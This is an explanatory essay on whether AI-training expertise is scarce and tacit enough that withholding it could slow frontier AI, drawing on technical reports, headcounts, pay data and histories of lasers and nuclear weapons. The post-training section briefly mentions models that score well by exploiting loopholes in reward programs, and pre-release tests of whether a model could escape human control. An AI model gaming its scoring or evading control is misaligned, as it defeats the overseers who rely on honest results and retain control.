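# Are the skills needed to build advanced AI scarce enough that withholding knowledge could slow its development?

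## What does it take to build an advanced AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which a training program adjusts while the model works through enormous quantities of text and practice problems. These models now write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

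Few people have trained a frontier model, and the companies that employ them publish less than they once did. Keeping their skill from spreading might delay the technology if the skill is scarce and hard to pass on. But if it is common, or if outsiders can work it out within months, secrecy might mostly affect which companies and countries lead. Knowing what these people do helps in judging which is the case.

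### From small experiments to release

Frontier labs describe their methods only in outline, so the fullest accounts come from developers who publish theirs. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) released six models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, together with the data, code and training logs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company Reflection's open-weight model, Beam, whose parameters anyone can download. A frontier lab may well do some things differently, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes the same two main stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining on text and then reinforcement learning.

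Work begins with small experiments, because the full-size run costs too much to repeat. Reflection's team tried every proposed change on a "ladder" of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one piece of text), before training Beam itself at 23 billion. For each rung they asked how much compute the old recipe would have needed to do as well as the new one. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, often counted in arithmetic operations. The team first fitted a curve to the old recipe's results:

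$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *C* is compute and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The exponent *b* is negative, so the loss falls towards a floor *c* as compute grows. If a changed recipe reaches loss *L* with compute *C*, its compute efficiency is

$$CE = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The part in brackets, raised to its power, is the compute the old recipe would have needed. A value of 1.2 means that the old recipe would have needed 20% more. Reflection's team treated changes of less than 5% as possible noise, and found that models with under half a billion active parameters gave little signal. Researchers call curves like this scaling laws. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of technical reports on open-weight models, traces them to work from 2020. Anthropic has a team for scaling laws, and its leader said in Air Street Press' *Turning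 compute into intelligence* that the team's job is to work out "how to turn compute into smarter models."

Anyone can apply the formula, but choosing what to test and noticing when a small test misleads are harder. For instance, Beam's final run went over some of its data several times. A small model trains for a shorter time and would normally see the same data only once, so its results would not show any harm from repetition. Reflection's team cut down the data at each rung to keep the number of passes about equal. Intuition is a poor guide to much of this. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that trains open models, warns that training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training material.

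Pretraining comes next and gives the model most of its knowledge. The model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each next one, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the resulting base model is generally not yet fit for practical tasks. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens in under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips.

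Much of the human effort goes into preparing the training text. Reflection started from 245 billion web pages and built separate filters for mathematical, scientific and programming pages. Its team calculated that the standard quality filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens it kept in those collections.

Engineers also have to step in when training goes wrong. In the K2 Team's largest model, the loss sometimes jumped with almost no warning. Near step 199,555 it rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The team's software restarted training from a copy saved 55 steps earlier, but the loss kept jumping at nearly the same place until the team went back to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later the problem returned, and the run restarted from a single saved copy more than forty times before going back further fixed it. The team had deliberately set no automatic stop on these restarts, so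 that an engineer would look at the problem and decide how far to go back.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which uses more carefully chosen text, longer documents and examples of a model using software tools. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that developers have published little about how they build this stage, and offers an open recipe for it.

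Post-training then turns the base model into something that does what people ask. Engineers train it on demonstrations of good answers, and often on people's judgements of its own answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. People choose the tasks, build the scoring programs, and watch for models that score well by exploiting loopholes. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The best-known early example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, went through two rounds of training on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, suggests that Qwen3, another Chinese model family, followed much the same order. Reflection's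 main reinforcement learning run took four weeks on about 10,500 chips and generated over 100 million attempts. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model (one for search, one for scientific reasoning and so on), merged them into one, looked for tasks the merged model did badly, and trained it on demonstrations of those tasks.

Developers test models throughout this process. The team behind Tülu 3, a 2024 open post-training project, evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of models in roughly four months, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Before release, Reflection also assessed whether Beam could materially help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control, and outside firms ran their own tests. The developer then decides whether to publish the parameters, sell access over the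 internet, or keep the model for its own staff.

The training recipe is the full set of choices made in building the model: its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), data mix, settings, order of training stages and software.

### Compute, data, insights and talent

Building an advanced AI model takes compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. Compute is the most expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple the previous year's amount. Data includes the text for pretraining and the tasks and demonstrations for post-training. Algorithmic insights are techniques or design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build, such as a more stable way to connect a model's layers. Talent means the people who find these insights and keep the whole process running.

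Developers can partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Better methods save compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Researchers define "effective compute" as compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods, so a lab that doubles its efficiency has twice the effective compute from the same chips. Compute can also produce data. The K2 Team's pretraining text included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens from its own data pipelines. AI systems can also take over some of the work of the people who build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models.

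These exchanges have limits, and the most important one for secrecy is that testing new methods also takes compute. Epoch AI notes that labs with fewer chips can try to compensate with better ideas, and credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with real innovations of this kind, but richer labs can run more experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to the final training runs of released models. The total compute used to develop a model can therefore rise even when the final run uses less. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably used more.

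Compute and researchers' work may be substitutes (more of one makes up for less of the other) or complements (each is of little use without the other). If they are good substitutes, a developer that lacks someone else's secret can buy more chips and use a less efficient method, but otherwise the missing knowledge holds it back however much it spends. It is not settled which they are. Tom's Hardware reports that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks a shortage of compute might not hold back rapid progress in software until late on, while Epoch AI counters that progress in software alone would stall if the two are complements. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on a model in which spending on compute also contributes to progress in methods.

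### Using a model, repeating a recipe, finding a better one

"AI skill" covers abilities that may differ greatly in how rare they are.

Using a model means writing good instructions for it, connecting it to other software, and perhaps adjusting it for a particular job, none of which requires knowing how to train one from scratch. Hugging Face advises teams to spend a few days building on an existing model before considering training their own.

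Repeating a known recipe may take fewer people than outsiders imagine. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Interconnects estimates that applying Tülu-style post-training takes two to four focused engineers. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher reproduced the core stages of post-training in weeks on a single compute node (in effect, one server).

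These figures deserve some caution. The first two are practitioners' estimates, and the Pluralis researcher started from somebody else's base model, which was small, with about 3 billion parameters. The K2 Team had trouble with its loss on a model more than a hundred times that size, even though the team had trained large models before. All three cases also depend on a recipe that somebody has written down, and outsiders have no such recipe for the leading models.

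Interconnects estimates that finding a better recipe at the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Most of the extra goes on things that turn out not to help. Hugging Face's team restarted one pretraining run after a trillion tokens, and reports that some promising results from small experiments did not hold at full size. The team's guide ranks how quickly a team can try things above almost everything else, on the grounds that people learn this work by doing it.

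So we can't infer much about scarcity at one level from scarcity at another. A country might have plenty of engineers who can follow a published recipe but very few people who could improve on it. How much secrecy could achieve depends on whether the recipe is hard to find or hard to repeat. If it is hard to find but easy to repeat, a single leak or publication can give a rival most of the benefit. If it is hard to repeat even with the instructions, because much of the skill is tacit knowledge (skill that people have not written down and often cannot fully write down), publication gives away less and the people who have the skill matter more.

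### Ways to withhold knowledge

Knowledge hoarding here means deliberately keeping know-how from others, whatever the motive. Companies may do it for profit, and companies or governments may do it for safety or national security.

The simplest way to withhold knowledge is not to publish it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Even a curve of past results can count as sensitive. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI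 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI judged that shared safety standards were worth this disadvantage, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve.

Companies can also try to stop departing staff from taking knowledge to rivals. A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to pass on what they know, and a non-compete agreement forbids them to join a rival for some period. A company can also limit each employee to the part of the project that their own work requires, so that nobody who leaves knows the whole method. Dividing staff too strictly, however, may slow the company down as well as its rivals. Interconnects advises training teams to avoid "information siloes" because people need to build quickly on what their colleagues have just found.

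Developers can also withhold knowledge by limiting access to the model. Outsiders who can question a model at length can learn from its answers and even train their own model on them, which is called distillation. A developer can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, cap or refuse suspicious use, sell only to approved customers, or keep its strongest model in-house. A developer that releases the model's weights openly gives up nearly all of this control, though it may still keep the data and the recipe private.

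Finally, a government can restrict knowledge by law. It might classify research, require a licence to send technical information abroad, or forbid publication of certain results. Unlike company secrecy, such rules can bind developers who would prefer to publish. They don't apply in other countries unless those governments adopt them too.

### Three effects that secrecy could have

Suppose a lab discovers a way to train equally good models with 30% less compute, and tells nobody.

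When a lab withholds a discovery, the frontier may advance more slowly. Other labs would have built on the discovery, and the lab that made it would have built on their improvements. These gains are spillovers, meaning benefits that one developer gets from research another paid for. If every lab withholds its discoveries, the spillovers stop, labs use compute to rediscover each other's results, and the first model with a given ability arrives later.

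Alternatively, followers could fall further behind while the leader continues at the same pace. The capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another reaching it, might grow from six months to a year. That would matter a great deal to the follower and to anyone worried about how many groups have a dangerous ability, but the first group would develop that ability just as soon.

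Withholding knowledge could also change who makes an advance while hardly changing when it happens. A second lab may find the same method on its own (independent rediscovery) or hire somebody who knows it. Another company or country then gets the credit, the customers or the military advantage.

These effects can occur together, but detecting each takes different evidence. Comparing two developers can reveal a follower's delay. A slower frontier is harder to establish because it requires estimating what the leading labs would have achieved if everyone had shared more. The question is whether the ability to find better recipes is rare enough, and slow enough to spread or be rediscovered, that withholding it would delay when anyone first reaches a given level of AI. If not, withholding it would leave that date roughly unchanged and affect only who gets there first and how far behind the others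 are.

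## How many people can do this work, and where are they?

AI researchers do not need a license, so no register shows how many there are. Estimates have to come from company headcounts, the author lists of technical reports and the number of graduates, none of which measures skill directly.

### Rough numbers

The best recent headcount comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Many of them are salespeople, lawyers and others who never train a model. If between a fifth and a half work on research and training, Anthropic has roughly 1,100 to 2,700 such people. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI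 and Google. Three labs of Anthropic's size would have about 3,000 to 8,000 research and training staff.

Gul also names 19 other companies that have their own models, four American and fifteen Chinese. DeepSeek gives some idea of how many people such a company needs. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, found more than 200 authors on five of its papers in 2025. If the 19 companies have between 100 and 300 such people each, they bring the total to between 5,000 and 14,000 people who work on training competitive models. This range rests on guesses about team sizes and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also leaves out smaller developers, such as Reflection and the K2 Team, and anyone who has left the field.

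Even the low estimate of 5,000 people is far more than it takes to repeat a known recipe. Practitioners think a handful of people could do it, so 5,000 could in principle staff several hundred teams. In practice the number would be lower, because most people at a large developer know only part of the process. Someone who builds filters for web pages, for example, may not know how to rescue a training run whose loss has just jumped.

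Far fewer people find the improvements that advance the frontier. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, and Anthropic had 85 at the start of that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Leading the field at that time therefore took at most a few hundred people, not all of them researchers.

Author lists are less helpful. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credited more than 3,000 people. Some of the increase reflects larger teams, since newer models also handle images, video and software tools, but some probably comes from crediting people more generously. A reasonable guess is that hundreds or a few thousand people can find important improvements.

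Anthropic told investors that talent is "one of our most important advantages", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). This is weak evidence of scarcity, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, and a company can depend on its staff even when it could replace them. Some of the people Anthropic says it needs aren't AI researchers. It has "limited experience" of running large data centre projects and would have to hire people who know how to do that, who can come from other industries.

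### Companies and universities

Companies made over 90% of 2025's notable AI models, according to the United Nations University (UNU), which cites Stanford University's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, whose researchers choose models that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attracted many citations. The list shows who has made notable models but not who else could make them.

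If universities lack people who can do this work, that would suggest that the skill exists only inside a few companies. But if what they lack is computing power, there might be many more people who could do the work if they had access to it.

Most of the evidence points to compute as the constraint. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* describes the new graduates as going into academic jobs rather than industry, reversing the earlier pattern. So universities have recently been gaining trained people. The K2 Team had enough chips and trained its models at a well-funded, experienced university institute. This shows that people can do this work outside a company, though it doesn't prove that an ordinary computer science department could do the same.

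Established academics have also been moving to labs with more compute. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between labs with more and less compute, but that moves from universities to companies with more compute are especially common. The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder* reports that Jelani Nelson, who chaired Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science division, recently took leave to join Anthropic's technical staff. Nelson is known for work on algorithms, so Anthropic was evidently willing to hire strong researchers from neighbouring subjects.

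Where the new PhDs go is harder to interpret. If frontier labs were desperate for anyone with advanced training, they would probably have hired more of these graduates. Perhaps the labs mainly want people who have already worked on large training runs, which a PhD student at a university with few chips can't do. Some students may also leave for industry before finishing a PhD, or never start one, and the figures would miss them.

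### The United States and China

The United States has the strongest labs and more AI researchers than any other country. Its organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, compared with 30 from China, according to Quartz's report on the Stanford survey. But Gul argues that three companies hold most of the frontier skill in the United States, while dozens of Chinese companies can train competitive models. These include DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan, a food-delivery company.

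If three American companies tightened their rules on publishing and hiring, those rules would cover a large share of the people working at the frontier, but no three companies could do that in China.

China's researchers also no longer depend much on training abroad. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. DeepSeek is only one company and may prefer to hire at home. Still, its staff built models that competed with American ones, so experience in an American lab can't be strictly necessary. Chinese research has also become more prominent. UNU reports that China accounted for 33 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. But citations measure only published research, and the most valuable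 training methods may never be published.

Chinese researchers who go to the United States usually stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Epoch AI also thinks the vast majority stay, and suggests that higher pay is part of the reason.

Stanford HAI (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. American labs will therefore have to rely more on people already in the country, or open offices elsewhere, even if the existing workforce isn't shrinking.

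The US and Chinese governments have both made it harder for skilled people to move between countries. In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B visa applications, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down in June 2026, that the government appealed, and that court orders still blocked its collection in late October. The government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265. Anthropic told investors that changes to immigration policy could make recruitment harder. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

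Such barriers can keep people from carrying know-how across borders, but they don't reduce the number of people who have it. A Chinese researcher who can't get an American visa may well join one of the fifteen Chinese companies on Gul's list, and the skill then builds up there.

### What pay can tell us

High pay is the most striking evidence that the skill is scarce. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. Kabir also puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee at $106,920 a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year.

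Employers don't usually pay this much for skills they can easily find elsewhere, but high pay can also have causes that have little to do with how many people could do the job.

One is the amount of compute that each person's decisions affect. Suppose that a lab can hire either of two researchers. Each would influence how it uses compute costing *B* dollars a year, and would save a fraction *e* of that cost through better methods. If these savings are all that the lab cares about, the most it should pay for the better researcher over the other is

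$$w_1 - w_2 = (e_1 - e_2)\,B$$

where *w* is a researcher's yearly pay. With $2 billion of compute, a researcher who saves 5% is worth $20 million a year more than one who saves 4%. Both are very good at the job, and losing the first would hardly stop the lab's work.

When a company spends as much on computing as Anthropic does, even a nine-figure pay offer could make sense for a fairly small advantage in skill. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on staff. Saving 1% on compute and infrastructure would have been worth about $89 million in those six months. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to $637 billion of future computing costs, or about $120 million per employee.

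However, if many people could deliver the same 5% saving, they would compete for the job and the premium would disappear. Very high pay therefore suggests that employers see real differences among the top candidates, but we can't infer from it how large those differences are or how long the next candidate would need to catch up.

A company might also pay to take a researcher away from a rival. A senior researcher knows which experiments failed and what the old employer plans to do next. Hiring that person brings in this knowledge and disrupts the other lab, which could be worth a great deal even if other people are equally able. Money can't guarantee that a recruit will stay, as the Meta recruit who left after a year shows.

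Junior pay is a better test, since people early in their careers know few secrets and usually direct less compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earned 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, with 14 months' pay a year, or $100,000 to $200,000 in total. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries were about twice as high.

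Beginners are unlikely to bring valuable secrets or control huge budgets, so those factors explain little of a $350,000 starting salary, and American labs probably do face strong competition for able young researchers. Yet DeepSeek paid much less for people who could build competitive models, so American salaries must partly reflect what employers there can afford. Quartz puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though it notes that the Chinese figure leaves out large sums from government funds.

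The average pay for all Anthropic staff needs even more careful interpretation, because much of it is in shares. Share-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase in the company's personnel costs in the first half of 2026, and cash for $510 million. The recorded cost of shares depends on how highly investors value the company when it grants them. High revenue per employee also makes generous pay easier, and it isn't a reliable sign of rare research skill. In Fried's comparison, Anthropic brought in $6.6 million per employee, and Supermicro, which builds servers, brought in $5.6 million.

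High pay is therefore good evidence that experienced people are hard to hire at short notice, but much weaker evidence that few others could learn the work.

### How fast the pool can grow

If training could fill the shortage in two years, withholding skilled people from a rival would delay the rival by at most about two years. Secrecy would be far more effective if the shortage lasted.

Anthropic's own growth shows how quickly a frontier lab can take in new people.

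| Date | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 |

The workforce doubled roughly every seven or eight months over this period. At least four in five of the current staff joined after the end of 2024, and the company released leading models throughout. Pay and headcount rose together, as one would expect if demand were growing quickly and supply more slowly. If the supply of suitable people had been fixed, higher pay would have moved them between labs without allowing the labs as a group to expand.

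Some of this hiring only moved people between AI labs. The VC Corner reports that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. That move added nobody to the world's supply of AI researchers, whereas Nelson's move from Berkeley brought someone into a frontier lab from outside. Headcounts don't distinguish between these two kinds of hire, and they also include the growing sales and support staff.

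The number of new PhDs each year is growing much more slowly than the labs. It rose 22% over two years, or about 10% a year, and at that rate it would take around seven years to double. The labs must therefore be finding most of their new staff in other companies, in neighbouring fields, or among people without a PhD.

Fast growth also creates a shortage of experience by simple arithmetic. Suppose that a newcomer needs *T* months to become fully experienced, and that the industry's research workforce doubles every *d* months. If nobody leaves, the experienced share of the workforce is

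$$s = 2^{-T/d}$$

If learning takes 24 months and the workforce doubles every eight months, only one person in eight is experienced, however talented the newcomers are. Labs can't raise that share across the industry by hiring from one another. If the workforce doubled every two years instead, half of it would be experienced. Today's bidding for senior people could therefore be largely due to the industry's rapid growth, and it could ease within a few years if that growth slowed.

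The two years in this example are an assumption, but new entrants provide some evidence that the learning time is short. Gul reports that the electronics company Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there is a poor measure of frontier skill, since cheap models can attract many users. Epoch AI also points out that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Xiaomi may also have hired people who learned the work elsewhere. Even so, a company with little history in the field assembled a capable team quickly.

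Practice on large models may be harder to expand than teaching. Any university can add places to a course, but a student can't learn to manage a training run on thousands of chips without access to that many, and even a rich lab does only a few full-size runs a year. The supply of experienced people therefore depends partly on how many organisations can afford to train large models. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips, so limits on the sale of American chips don't fully control where people can get that practice.

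## How much of the skill is unwritten, and can a new team acquire it?

A company that can't hire experienced people has to learn the work from what others have written down, or by trial and error. How long that takes depends on how much of the skill is unwritten.

### Bicycles, lasers and bombs

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. Polanyi worked out that for a given lean, the curvature of the path *κ* should depend on the speed *v* like this:

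$$\kappa \propto \frac{1}{v^{2}}$$

Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it wouldn't help somebody who can't ride.

The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics when he traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

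The builders withheld some information on purpose. One scientist admitted to having told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." But they also left out details because they didn't know those details mattered. In an example Collins later gave Physics Today, somebody working from the circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and copied it.

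But the delays were mostly short. About eighteen months after the first news of the laser, seven British laboratories had built one or were building one. Collins estimates that one group wasted perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to machine its electrodes to a precise mathematical curve. Another group had filed the same part roughly into shape, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. So the need for tacit knowledge made the laser very hard to copy from papers, but it delayed skilled groups by months rather than years. Collins picked a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and it may matter less in other fields.

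Tacit knowledge can also matter for much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, which Western laboratories managed to repeat only about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial in Nature, treats the importance of tacit knowledge as debatable. It also recounts how the failed repetitions bred mistrust between the two sides, which probably made it harder for them to learn from each other.

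MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers trained no successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent them, even if they still had the old documents.

MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of building the first atomic bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the designers among them insisted that computer models had not replaced their judgement.

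Other countries' attempts to copy the bomb are more relevant to secrecy. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. According to American officials, Pakistan needed several years to master a proven design that China had given it.

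However, nearly all these countries also had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows the work down. The Soviet Union still built a bomb, and so did France and China, whose designers seem to have had little or no personal contact with people who had already built one.

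### Meta's log of a large training run

AI research has unusually good documentation of what a written recipe leaves out. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with the log its engineers kept while training it. The log runs to 114 pages and covers 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, which estimates that the training program was running for only 52–59% of that time.

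Meta's team tried to match OpenAI's GPT-3, largely using the settings OpenAI had published. The difficulties the team still had, summarised in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), give some idea of what a team needs besides a published recipe.

Many involved hardware. The run used 992 chips, and over two months hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

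The loss also repeatedly shot up, and the engineers had to work out why. They noticed that two other readings tended to go wrong at the same time: a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, and the size of the signals in the model's final layer. So they chose restart points where the scaling factor was still healthy and the signals would shrink afterwards. They also lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Some ideas failed. For example, they switched to a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

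The team's own settings may have caused part of the trouble. Among the smaller OPT models, the learning rate mostly falls as the models get larger, which is the usual practice. But the team started the largest model at a rate 50% higher than the next largest model's, and then had to lower it.

Google's engineers dealt with the same problem differently. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the loss of Google's PaLM, another large model from 2022, jumped on about twenty occasions, and that the team recovered by going back to an earlier copy and skipping some of the training data. PaLM's developers reported that the skipped data caused no jump when they trained a different saved copy on it. So the data alone did not cause the jumps, and the remedy worked although nobody fully understood why. Similarly, one of the laser builders Collins interviewed had four conflicting theories of how the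 laser worked.

Choosing the data mix also took judgement. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because those parts made a test model with 1.3 billion parameters less stable. They left out other parts they "otherwise deemed unsuitable", without saying why. A reader can copy the list but won't learn from it how to choose from a new collection.

The test model revealed a problem with the data before the full-size run, but it couldn't reveal every problem. A talk on OPT at the engineering conference @Scale covered the limits of extrapolating from small experiments, and numerical problems that can appear midway through training. Engineers have to judge which results from small experiments to trust, and they get few chances to find out whether they were right.

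### How AI differs from lasers and bombs

Engineers have since built much of this skill into software and standard settings. *BLOOM* (2022) describes an open model almost the same size as OPT-175B. A large group of researchers began training it a few months after Meta's model. Its loss jumped only once and quickly recovered, and the team had to intervene less often. One likely reason is that BLOOM's developers used a 16-bit number format that covers a far wider range of values than the one Meta used. Any team can choose this format, and it removes the need for the scaling factor that Meta's engineers had spent weeks learning to watch.

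Newcomers can skip skills that have gone out of date like this. But training runs still become unstable, and someone has to diagnose the new kinds of instability. The K2 Team, for example, restarted forty-odd times in a single stretch of training.

Keeping the chips running has also become more automated. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3's largest model on about 16,000 chips, and only three required significant manual work. Training OPT-175B took 35 manual restarts, more than a hundred times as many per chip, although Meta may not have counted manual work the same way in both cases.

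More chips still mean more trouble, because a single failure can stop the whole run. If each of *N* chips causes an interruption once every *m* hours on average, the time between interruptions is

$$t = \frac{m}{N}$$

Llama 3's run had an interruption about every three hours, so *m* was roughly 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. With 480 chips, the same reliability would mean an interruption every four or five days. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes training a 65-billion-parameter open model on 480 chips, reports something close to this, with hardware trouble almost every week. With 100,000 chips, interruptions would come every half hour. The team with 480 chips could manage by keeping four spare machines and restarting the run when something broke. A team with 100,000 chips needs software that recovers from failures with almost no human help, and it can't properly test that software on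 a small cluster.

Some of this knowledge is also local, since a team can't learn from a manual which machines in a new cluster are unreliable. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a brand-new cluster, which made faulty chips more likely, and hardware was the most common cause of interruptions.

Perhaps the biggest difference from lasers is that people can copy code exactly. Nobody thought to include the length of the capacitor's wire in the circuit diagram. But a complete training program contains every setting, whether or not its author knows that the setting matters, so somebody who runs it on the same data and similar chips should get nearly the same model. This only helps if the developer publishes the program and the data. A frontier lab's technical report usually contains neither, so it can omit important details, as the circuit diagram did.

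Results also come back faster in AI. A laser that doesn't work gives few clues, whereas a training program reports the loss at every step, and researchers can try many changes on small models in a day. But some mistakes stay hidden for a long time. Hugging Face, for example, restarted its training run after a trillion tokens because a bug had given separate parts of the model the same random starting numbers. The loss had looked normal, and the team became suspicious only because the new model was doing worse on tests than a smaller, older one had at the same stage.

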